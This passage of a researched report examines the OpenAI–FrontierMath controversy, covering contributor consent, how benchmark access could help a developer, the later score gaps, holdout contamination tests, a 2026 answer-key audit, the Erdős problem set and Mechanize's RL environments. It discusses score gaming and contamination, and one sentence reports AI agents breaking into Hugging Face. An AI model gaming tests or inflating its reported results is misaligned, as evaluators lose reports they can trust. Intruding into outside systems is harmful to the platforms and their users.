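The mathematicians who contributed to FrontierMath had a separate grievance. Meemi put their number at about 100 and did not know how many had heard of OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, a mathematics doctoral student, reported on Twitter that most of the contributors she had asked were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known of the company's exclusive access. Her report was second-hand, and people asked during a scandal may overstate their reluctance. Still, they had lost the chance to decide beforehand, whatever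 they would have chosen.

At least one contributor had suspected OpenAI's involvement. In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a mathematician who worked on the project wrote that it had been clear from the start, "reading between the lines", that it had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. They thought the work did less for safety, relative to what it did for capabilities, than their other research, and they drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. Looking back, they thought they had been right to stay, because it was a good way to learn about work with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous". They had since started thinking about benchmarks for AI models' dispositions, which were closer to their own safety research.

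This testimony partly helps Epoch, since it suggests that an attentive contributor could infer the sponsor and reasonably carry on. It also weakens the idea that the sponsor's identity made no difference, because one person nearly left just from suspecting it.

Meemi also pointed out that many people will accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mostly by Open Philanthropy than for a project commissioned by OpenAI. A writer who took $300 for a problem may have considered part of the work a donation to research. Meemi regarded this as a minor issue, though an apology does not resolve it.

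One LessWrong commenter suspected that Epoch had said little about OpenAI's involvement because it knew some mathematicians would refuse to contribute. Meemi offered a more innocent possibility, that the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI, and those who knew the details may not have thought about how contributors would feel. The commenter replied that news this important would normally have reached the mathematicians unless someone was reluctant to pass it on.

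The evidence does not settle the question, but what happened after 20 December counts against Epoch either way. Epoch had permission to name OpenAI publicly by then, yet according to both Meemi and bruce it still did not contact the contributors. The contract could no longer explain this, although an oversight could.

### Help to OpenAI

Some people would have objected even to a fully disclosed deal. One LessWrong commenter wrote that some contributors had probably hoped to reduce the risk from AI by helping to build "bright line warning signs", but had instead given OpenAI a score to optimise, which would bring dangerous systems closer. On this view, Epoch's main fault was doing capabilities work, and the secrecy made it worse by drawing in people who would have refused to contribute if they had known.

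Others doubted that the help mattered much. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself and lost only a little time. Another LessWrong user agreed that Epoch had made a mistake but guessed that the good of informing the world about AI's abilities outweighed the harm from any acceleration.

Part of the disagreement came from different ideas of what Epoch was for. When one reader asked why FrontierMath counted as a safety project, another correctly answered that Epoch had never called it one. Epoch's stated purpose was to help the AI community and the public measure what models can do. On a later page about its funding, Epoch described itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world. Contributors who cared about safety had inferred a commitment to safety from Epoch's funders and social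 circle, as a donor might have done in 2023. A donor could at least have read Epoch's plans then and asked about them, whereas the mathematicians did not know there was a client to ask about.

### What Epoch promised

In its statement, Epoch promised future contributors access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and promised to disclose both publicly without being asked. It was contacting the FrontierMath mathematicians individually to answer their questions. By 2026, Epoch's FrontierMath page stated that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to a subset of it.

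Critics had asked for more than Epoch promised. One LessWrong reader wanted it to commit publicly, and ideally in a legally binding form, to disclose all funding from for-profit organisations, give no company access to its benchmarks and sign no confidentiality agreements about funding or access. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* called for written rules on whether a company may use a benchmark for training, for validation or only for a final evaluation. Epoch's promises covered disclosure but did not restrict whom it would work for or what a sponsor could do with the problems. They therefore addressed the complaints about concealment and consent, but not the one about helping OpenAI.

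Epoch was also developing a benchmark of how well AI models operate a computer, and readers asked whether OpenAI or another company would get the data. An Epoch employee replied that the work was not yet far enough along to require major public disclosures. The employee's best guess was that Epoch would keep the new benchmark entirely private and under its own control "to the extent this is feasible for us", but the employee added that this was not a public commitment on Epoch's behalf. A reader asked whether keeping FrontierMath private had been feasible in the same sense. The employee, who had not taken part in the negotiations, was not sure but thought better terms had been possible, because Besiroglu had said Epoch should have pushed harder for openness.

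## What OpenAI could gain from access to the problems

Critics of the contract feared that it would help OpenAI build more capable models sooner. Once Epoch finished the holdout set, OpenAI would have 250 problems with solutions, and it could test unreleased models on them as often as it liked. The value of this access depends on whether a developer uses the problems in ways that improve the model or in ways that mostly raise its score.

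### Training on the problems

The crudest use of the problems is to train a model on them. With reinforcement learning, a developer can have a model attempt each problem many times, check the answers with a script and reward the attempts that succeed. This requires only the final answers. A developer that also has the mathematicians' written solutions can train the model to imitate them.

Either method would probably raise the FrontierMath score far more than the model's general mathematical ability, since a model can partly memorise 250 problems. The closest experiment used a different kind of test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures with increasing shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a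 test set of similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

One LessWrong reader asked why the problems mattered to a company that already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on. Another answered that good, hard benchmarks are much scarcer than training data. If so, OpenAI had a selfish reason to keep its promise, since training on the problems would have spoiled them as a test. Even someone who wrote a post expressing worry about the deal thought the set was too valuable for OpenAI to let a model memorise it.

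### Hill-climbing

OpenAI could also use the 250 problems for hill-climbing, which means using scores on them to choose between training recipes or between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). If Epoch held the problems and tested only finished models, OpenAI would get one score after making all those choices. It could learn something from that score for its next model, but it would get this feedback a few times a year instead of whenever it wanted.

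Access to FrontierMath became more useful for hill-climbing as models got better. Checkpoints of a model as strong as o3 solve enough problems for an improvement to show, but the best models tested at FrontierMath's launch solved at most 2% of the problems, which would be five out of 250. A small experimental model would have solved one or none under any training recipe, so its score could not have shown which recipe was better. A LessWrong commenter's argument that most of the benefit would come from testing many small models cheaply is therefore doubtful for 2024.

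There is decent evidence that hill-climbing produces real progress. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) reviews the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's case that benchmarks have driven machine learning forward, along with studies of two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After researchers had competed on both for years, others recreated the test sets. The models' scores changed but their ranking stayed the same, so the models that had looked better generally were better. According to the review, rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A company can meet that condition when comparing variants of its own model, but outsiders comparing rival companies' models usually can't.

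A hard benchmark is also more valuable when the others have become too easy. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, said that if all benchmarks were saturated, the premium on being the one team with an unsaturated one "would be huge". He was talking about benchmark builders, but an AI developer with privileged access to such a benchmark would have a similar advantage. Mathematics was close to that situation in late 2024, although OpenAI may have had hard private tests of its own.

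### How much luck can add to a score

A score on 250 problems is partly luck. If a model gets a share s of n problems right, the typical size of the chance error, called the standard error, is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

Miller (2024) recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers print the standard error beside every score. For a model that solves 25% of 250 problems, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75/250), or about 2.7 percentage points.

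Suppose a developer scores 20 equally good variants, each with a true score of 25%, and reports only the best result. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 standard errors above the true score, so the developer will report about 30% even though nobody has trained on the test.

The real gain would be smaller than 5 points, because that figure assumes the variants' errors are independent, and all 20 variants face the same problems. Miller, who works at Anthropic, separates luck in which questions are on the test from luck in how a model answers them on a given run. If the questions happen to suit this family of models, every variant benefits, so that luck doesn't increase the gain from picking the best one.

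For example, each variant might always solve 25 of the problems, have an even chance of solving each of another 75, and never solve the remaining 150. The average is still 25%, but scores now vary by only about 1.7 percentage points from run to run. The table compares the two cases.

| Variants scored | Average gain from reporting the best, independent errors | Average gain, 75 uncertain problems |
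|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 5.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 6.9 points | 4.3 points |

Selection of this kind could not have produced o3's result. On the 180 problems of the November version, the best of 20 scores would be only about 4% for a model with a true score of 2%. But selection could easily decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena, submitted two identical copies of one model to the site under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models.

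A developer with unlimited access can also average repeated runs to reduce the effect of luck when comparing training recipes. Suppose one recipe is truly 3 points better than another. With the 75 uncertain problems, a single run of each would identify the better recipe about 89% of the time, and an average of four runs each would identify it about 99% of the time. For anyone worried about acceleration, this use is more important because it gives the developer a better model as well as a better score.

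### Checking a grader of reasoning

Some developers judge a model's reasoning as well as its final answers by using a process reward model, which is another AI model that grades each step. They can use the grades to reward good steps during training, or to choose between lines of reasoning while the model is answering. A grader that gives high marks to bad steps will steer the model towards them, so developers need worked solutions to check the grader against.

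OpenAI could use FrontierMath's solutions to check a grader even if it never trained on them. For example, if a model skipped the smoothness check in the sample problem about the curve, a developer with the written solution could see whether its grader had noticed the omission.

The LessWrong post that raised this possibility did not claim that OpenAI had done it, and outsiders did not know whether o3 used a step grader. A reader asked why OpenAI couldn't set aside some of its own training problems instead. The post's author doubted that these would work as well. That is plausible, since a grader can do well on problems like those it was trained on and fail on harder ones. But 250 solutions is a small set, and OpenAI could have paid experts to mark its models' reasoning directly. This gain is more speculative than the one from hill-climbing.

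### Publicity

OpenAI also got an impressive result to announce. Few people can judge a model's mathematics, so a high score on a nonprofit's test that Fields medallists had called very hard was more persuasive than a high score on OpenAI's own test would have been. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) notes that investors, policymakers and journalists increasingly treat benchmark scores as shorthand for how good AI systems are. A high score can bring in money and recruits, and so accelerate AI even if the company learns nothing from the problems.

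Owning the problems had some marketing value for OpenAI, because it could run the test privately, see the score and then decide whether to put it in the o3 announcement. Its competitors could not prepare in the same way. Meemi, however, thought the marketing value would be about the same whether or not OpenAI owned the problems.

A sponsor might also try to influence what a benchmark measures. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a firm can put effort into changing how much weight a benchmark gives to different abilities. The firm gains by shifting weight towards abilities where it is ahead, and gains more when more depends on the score or the design is easier to influence. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that OpenAI steered Epoch towards problems that suited o3. In its statement, Epoch AI argued that working with industry sponsors makes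 a benchmark "more impactful for the AI field". That is probably true, but people who want the field to slow down would see it as a drawback.

### Would OpenAI have had these gains anyway?

OpenAI could easily have afforded to hire mathematicians to write a similar set of problems. If it would have done so, Epoch sped up OpenAI's work only by what OpenAI gained from having the problems sooner. For example, if an equally good set would have taken three months longer, and having the set made OpenAI's work on mathematics 5% faster, Epoch brought that work forward by four or five days. Both numbers are invented, but the real ones would have to be far larger for Epoch to have saved OpenAI months.

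Recruiting would have been harder, however. Lionel Levine, the contributor who had drafted an email withdrawing from the project, had only guessed that OpenAI was the sponsor. He and others might have turned down an offer from OpenAI itself. The company could have paid more or found other people, but a test it wrote itself would not have had the credibility of an outside one.

McAleese denied that FrontierMath data had guided o1 or o3. The denial is believable because the problems arrived so late, and for the same reason access to them probably did little or nothing to improve o3. But the denial did not cover later models, and OpenAI would have the problems from the start when developing those.

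McAleese also wrote that "hard uncontaminated benchmarks are incredibly valuable", and Besiroglu had said something similar about AI companies in general. This is a good reason to believe that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but it gives little reason to think the access was harmless, because much of a clean test's value to a developer is that it shows which changes to a model work. Meemi challenged people to name valuable uses of such a test that don't guide development at all. There are a few, such as deciding whether a finished model needs stronger safeguards, but a company that finds its new model weak at number theory will normally try to fix that weakness.

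### If Epoch had kept the problems

If Epoch had kept every problem to itself and tested only finished models, developers would have lost the quick feedback, but they could still have used the published scores to guide their work. In *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, a mathematician objected to the whole project on these grounds, calling it extremely dangerous because it gave AI developers an attractive target. This objection would apply almost equally whoever held the problems.

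Recent research gives this objection some support. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were too close to tell apart reliably. Keeping the test data private made little difference, while having experts write or select the questions helped. Only four of the benchmarks were private, though, so the comparison is weak. Models may also saturate a private benchmark simply because they are improving generally.

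*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how benchmarks influence investment. Six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. The simulation also includes funders, a regulator, the media and an evaluator that publishes scores. Each benchmark rewards some mixture of six abilities, including reasoning, coding and safety, but the developers never see the exact mixture. They guess at it, correct the guess whenever a score surprises them, and invest in the abilities they think benchmarks reward and customers value. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than the customers' needs warrant.

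The researchers then compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions and weighting the evaluator withholds. Privacy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Developers in the simulation can optimise for a benchmark they have never seen by watching their own scores. Dave and colleagues built that behaviour in, so the simulation cannot show how strongly real companies optimise for benchmarks. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. If real developers behave like this, keeping FrontierMath private would have made OpenAI's hill-climbing slower and less precise without preventing it.

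### Informing the public and speeding up AI

Some people who worry about AI risk think measuring AI capabilities publicly is worthwhile even if it somewhat speeds up AI progress. The fullest case for this is *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 essay written at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. The essay acknowledges that better evaluations could attract investment and help researchers make progress, but offers a "wild guess" that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

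The essay gives several reasons besides the familiar one that published results mostly inform outsiders. Governments and companies choose precautions largely based on capabilities, so developers who underestimate their models will take too few. Extra investment now also uses up easy improvements that somebody would otherwise make later. The author suggested that speeding AI up by a day now might slow it by half a day later, when time to prepare would be more valuable.

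Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument when he recommended a grant to pilot another Epoch benchmark. In Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI*, he wrote that credible benchmarks are very valuable for informing policymakers and prompting them to act.

A critic on LessWrong saw less than a 15% chance that better understanding was worth giving up some time to prepare. Epoch's leaders avoided talking publicly about AI risk, the critic argued, so people would see the scores without hearing why they should worry. A later case suggests that even alarming public scores may not be enough to prevent harm. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), a staff member wrote that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably "ringing alarm bells" before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

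Even if the 2023 essay is right, its argument justifies only publishing scores, which everybody can read. OpenAI's access to the problems informed only OpenAI, so the argument justifies that access only if Epoch could not have produced the public scores without granting it. Epoch said that building the benchmark took substantial resources. A commenter added that Epoch might not have been able to afford to test models at full strength. The commenter estimated that running o3 on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, had cost OpenAI around $400,000, enough to pay two or three Epoch researchers for a year.

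Both difficulties are real, but neither required OpenAI to have the solutions. A sponsor can pay for a benchmark without seeing the answers, and OpenAI could have run o3 at its own expense and sent the model's answers to Epoch for marking. OpenAI might have refused to pay on those terms, and Epoch has not said whether it proposed them.

The deal also made the scores less informative to the public. In early 2025 a FrontierMath contributor agreed with a critic who would not have known what a score of 60% implied about a model's mathematical ability. Publishing problems once all the leading models could solve them would help by letting mathematicians see what the models had mastered, but the contributor presumed that OpenAI's exclusive rights ruled this out.

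## What later tests showed about FrontierMath scores, 2025 to 2026

By late April 2025 Epoch had itself run FrontierMath on two of OpenAI's reasoning models, and each scored less than half of what OpenAI had announced. The first was o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3. OpenAI released it on 31 January and reported that, with a Python tool and on its highest reasoning setting, it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI called these numbers provisional. Glazer wrote on LessWrong that Epoch tested the public model on the same setting and got 11%.

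The second was o3 itself, which OpenAI had presented in December with a score of 25.2% and released in April. In Epoch's test it scored about 10%, a result TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates to 18 April. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the public one.

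Glazer pointed out that each model's announcement had included one score of 10% or less (for o3, the dark bar on OpenAI's chart) and another of 25% or more. Epoch's results were close to the lower scores, and OpenAI had publicised the higher ones.

### Why the figures differed

Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests, but its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible causes: a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results), more computing power per answer, or a different set of problems. Other published figures help narrow down the cause.

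The different problem sets cannot fully explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores. OpenAI used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, and Epoch used 290 from the February 2025 version. In Epoch's test, o3-mini scored 11%, or about 32 problems. Even if all 32 were among OpenAI's 180, and o3-mini also solved the ten problems Epoch had left out because they were public, it would have solved 42 of the 180, or 23%, well short of OpenAI's 32%. The same calculation for o3 gives at most 22%.

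Access to tools doesn't explain much either, because both organisations let the model run Python. Tool quality may have mattered, though. Epoch's scaffold stops each calculation after 30 seconds and keeps nothing in memory between calculations, while OpenAI did not describe its scaffold.

Allowing several attempts can raise a score a great deal. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, solved 29% of the problems in one run, 35% in at least one of two runs, 43% in at least one of eight and 46% in at least one of 32. But OpenAI said o3-mini's 32% was for first attempts, so extra attempts could have contributed only if the model's scaffold made several internally and submitted one. OpenAI did not say how many attempts it had used for o3.

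Computing power is the best-supported cause. Glazer read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found it extremely long. The model questioned its own steps, caught mistakes and backtracked until it reached a solution it was confident in. He was "pretty sure" that no member of the public could get it to perform that well. Epoch's scaffold at the time cut models off after 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Raising such a limit may do little by itself, though. When Epoch gave GPT-5 ten times as many tokens, its score rose from 25% to 29%, and it had reached the old limit on only 3% of the problems. OpenAI must also have had a way to make the model use the extra tokens. Epoch raised its limit tenfold in November 2025 because newer models were hitting it more often.

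The released o3 was also a different model from the December version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its visual puzzles, BusinessGhana reports.

None of these causes involves cheating, and the gap is poor evidence of it. If OpenAI had trained o3-mini on the solutions, the public model would have scored well in Epoch's test too, unless OpenAI had used them only to train a separate internal version. The more reasonable complaint is that people took the 25% and 32% scores to describe models they would soon be able to use.

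OpenAI's and Epoch's results also differed on which problems o3-mini could solve. In OpenAI's test, it did almost as well on research-level Tier 3 as on the whole set. Epoch tested the medium setting and found a much higher success rate in Tier 1 than in the other two tiers. The results may differ because long reasoning helps most on hard problems. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by an olympiad medallist, suggests instead that a similar share of the problems in each tier may have needed few ideas.

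### What the holdout set could detect

The holdout comparisons that Epoch eventually published concern later models, and none covers o3 or o3-mini.

By then Epoch was withholding more from OpenAI than it had first described. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237. In the harder Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions. The Tier 4 holdout is stronger because OpenAI has received neither the problems nor the solutions for the other 20.

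The table also includes GPT-5 Pro's results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro's results from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The counts for Tiers 1–3 are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Tier | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved in the holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
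| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

Only the last row shows the pattern that contamination would produce, and Epoch says the difference there is not statistically significant. That is true, but a test this small would miss most effects worth worrying about. If a model's true solve rate is s on both groups, and the groups contain n and m problems, the standard error of the gap between its two scores is

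√(s(1 − s)(1/n + 1/m)).

With a solve rate of 25%, 50 held-out problems and 250 others, the standard error of the gap between the two scores is 6.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap must be about twice the standard error, or 13 points, to be significant. Even if a model had a real advantage of 13 points on the problems its developer had seen, the gap would be significant only about half the time. The advantage would have to be about 19 points for the test to detect it four times out of five. The test could not detect the few points that a developer might gain by choosing the best of 20 variants.

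The observed gap for GPT-5.4 Pro was 10 points, below the threshold of about 15. The true gap could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 points in the opposite direction to 25 points in the same direction, so access to the solutions may have helped the model considerably or not at all.

The Tier 4 results look more reassuring, because all three models did better on problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch reported "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. But if the two groups of problems were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier for AI models, and that difference could hide an advantage from seeing the other solutions.

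Models from companies without access to the problems would provide a better comparison. If Google's and Anthropic's models also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap for OpenAI's models would be what an honest developer should expect. If those models scored 50 points higher, it would look as though OpenAI's models had had help with the other problems. Epoch had already run rival models on Tier 4, but it published no such breakdown with these results.

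### The 2026 audit

All these comparisons depended on a correct answer key. In October 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, and allowed for an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Three months later it corrected two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and one with a faulty statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro got credit for both. Epoch also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the problem as written, but the grader had marked them wrong.

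On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the flags, Epoch released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338 of the original 350.

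OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the old version of Tier 4 and 73% on the new one, which fits 17 of 48 private problems in the old version and 30 of 41 in the new. Removing the seven bad problems could have raised the score only to 41%. GPT-5.5 also solved 13 more problems, but Epoch had corrected only 12, so a luckier run or different settings must have helped a little. Most of the increase probably came from GPT-5.5 solving the corrected problems.

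The errors also change the meaning of one of Epoch's forecasts. In October 2025 Epoch pooled all its model runs and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. It guessed that the total would stay below 70% however many times the models were run, and thought about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the day. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, many of the ones that Epoch thought were out of reach probably went unsolved because of those errors.

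The audit matters less for the disputed 2025 scores than its size suggests. A model rarely gets undeserved credit because of a wrong answer key, so the old scores were more likely too low than too high. If o3 could not have earned credit on a third of the 180 problems, its 45 correct answers were 38% of the other 120, and Epoch's 10% for the released model would become about 15%. The gap between the two scores would still need explaining, since both tests used largely the same faulty problems.

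The errors also provide a check on cheating. A model that had memorised OpenAI's copy of the answers would have repeated the wrong ones, and its score would have dropped when Epoch corrected the key. GPT-5.5's score instead more than doubled, which is decent evidence that it had not memorised the old Tier 4 answers, though it is not direct evidence about o3.

The holdout comparisons are less reliable because they all used the uncorrected problems. If errors were more common among the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had than among the 20 it didn't have, that alone could explain why the held-out problems looked easier. Epoch's changelog doesn't break down the errors by group.

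### Tier 4 is solved

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, which matches 40 of 41 problems solved. If that count is right, the model missed at most one of the problems Epoch had kept from OpenAI, so leaked answers cannot explain the score.

The scores OpenAI published for other models were less steady. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within about three hours and stood at 83% the next day. The initial drop amounts to four problems on a set of 41. The score for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and scaffold, and that it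 had made fixes to give its best estimates.

Less than three weeks later, Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem, henry reported in the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Tao had expected AI to need at least several years to solve the research-level problems he saw in 2024. AI solved the last of the Tier 4 problems, which Epoch had designed to be even harder, less than 15 months after their release in July 2025.

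Mathematicians who looked at earlier Tier 4 solutions found both real mathematics and shortcuts. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved Joel Hass's topology problem, he proposed a harder version, and the model solved that too. The number theorist Ken Ono generally approved of the solution to his problem but thought the written explanation lacked rigour. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that both relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have avoided much of the work on another problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about.

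### Problems without a known answer

With the old problems nearly used up, Epoch turned to problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the first such collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which sorts them by how significant a solution would be. Each solution is an object that is hard to find but that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems.

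*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which introduced a second collection, describes the format's drawbacks. Most open problems ask for a proof, so they don't fit the format. The object a problem asks for may not exist, and Epoch estimated that this is true of 10–40% of the problems in the first collection. Epoch also has to write a separate checking program for each problem, and in July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

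FrontierMath Erdős, launched on 1 September 2026, consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open as of August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved there. He looked for the hardest and most interesting problems, and required that a human solution be worthy of a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in the proof checker Lean, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

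The first conjecture on Bloom's list, for example, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Doubling each time gives a set of n numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős conjectured that the largest member can never be smaller than some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He called the problem, which dates from 1931, "perhaps my first serious problem". Before 2026 the best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

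That solution did not count towards Astra's score because it cost $405. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, within the limits, Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. When Epoch ran Astra again on the two problems it had solved, it solved one in all six attempts and the other in all four, which makes the difference more meaningful than two against zero would normally be. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems in all, at a total cost of over $220,000.

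Because nobody has solved these problems, their solutions cannot leak, a sponsor cannot own them, and a model whose training data ends before August 2026 cannot have memorised them. There is also no answer key that could contain errors, although somebody could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. A model must supply a complete proof, so a lucky guess or a numerical shortcut does not count. The drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the ordinary proof took 18 pages, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

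A solution may still rely more on published methods than on new ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take time to tell which. The problems and testing software are public, so no company has privileged access, but every developer can use them to repeatedly test and improve its models. That will concern people who object to giving developers a target. However, a developer that improves its score will have settled a question mathematicians care about.

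The protection also weakens as people publish solutions. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. No model Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include any of the solutions. For later models, Epoch can drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare scores on the rest. That would leave 51 problems for a model trained on data up to November.

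## Mechanize's launch, its product and its case for automation, April 2025 to 2026

Mechanize announced its launch on 17 April 2025, a day before the news that the released o3 had scored only about 10% on FrontierMath. Its chief executive was Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, and his co-founders were the Epoch researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. Barnett had already left Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, according to Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

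The founders wanted to bring about "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, proposed to build simulated workplaces where AI models could learn everything people do at their jobs, including using a computer, working with others, and finishing long tasks that have no clear test of success. They called the market "absurdly large" because employers pay workers about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

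Those figures measure what employers now pay workers, which is far more than Mechanize could earn. If AI could do a job, competition between AI companies would push the price of that work well below the old wage, and a firm that sold training material to those companies would get only a small part of that lower price. Lazarus (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*, put the global market for reinforcement learning at roughly $11.6 billion, or about 0.02% of the world's wages.

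Some of the investors worked for likely customers. Sholto Douglas was a researcher at Anthropic, and Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist. The company's website does not list Dean, who appears only in the version of the announcement that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *You Better Mechanize*. The other investors were Nat Friedman, who had also paid for the FrontierMath pilot, the investor Daniel Gross, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Marcus Abramovitch.

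Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be worth more in the roles AI could not fill. But if Mechanize fully succeeded, there would be no such roles. He added that if wages did fall, people also get income from rents, dividends and welfare. That would help people who own assets or live in a country that shares out the gains, but the launch announcement did not say what would happen to anyone else.

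### How an RL environment trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the model so that choices leading to high scores become more likely. Mechanize makes the tasks and the graders. The company's *What working at Mechanize is like* compares a task to a take-home test for a job applicant.

Suppose a company has an invoicing web application that its customers use in 12 languages. The model must add a button that downloads all of a customer's invoices as a spreadsheet. The example is invented, but its parts follow Mechanize's description.

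1. The environment starts a sealed-off copy of a computer containing the application's code and documentation, and gives the model the instructions.
2. The model works with the tools an engineer would have. It can search and edit files, run the application and run the existing tests, and it may take hundreds of steps.
3. When the model stops, the grader runs tests the model has not seen. They press the button, compare the spreadsheet with a correct one and check that one customer cannot download another's invoices.
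4. A second AI model reads the new code with a checklist. One item is whether the button's label comes from the application's translation files, as all its other labels do.
5. The grader turns the results into a single number, the reward. Here it is 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.
6. The developer has the model attempt the task several times and uses the rewards to update it.

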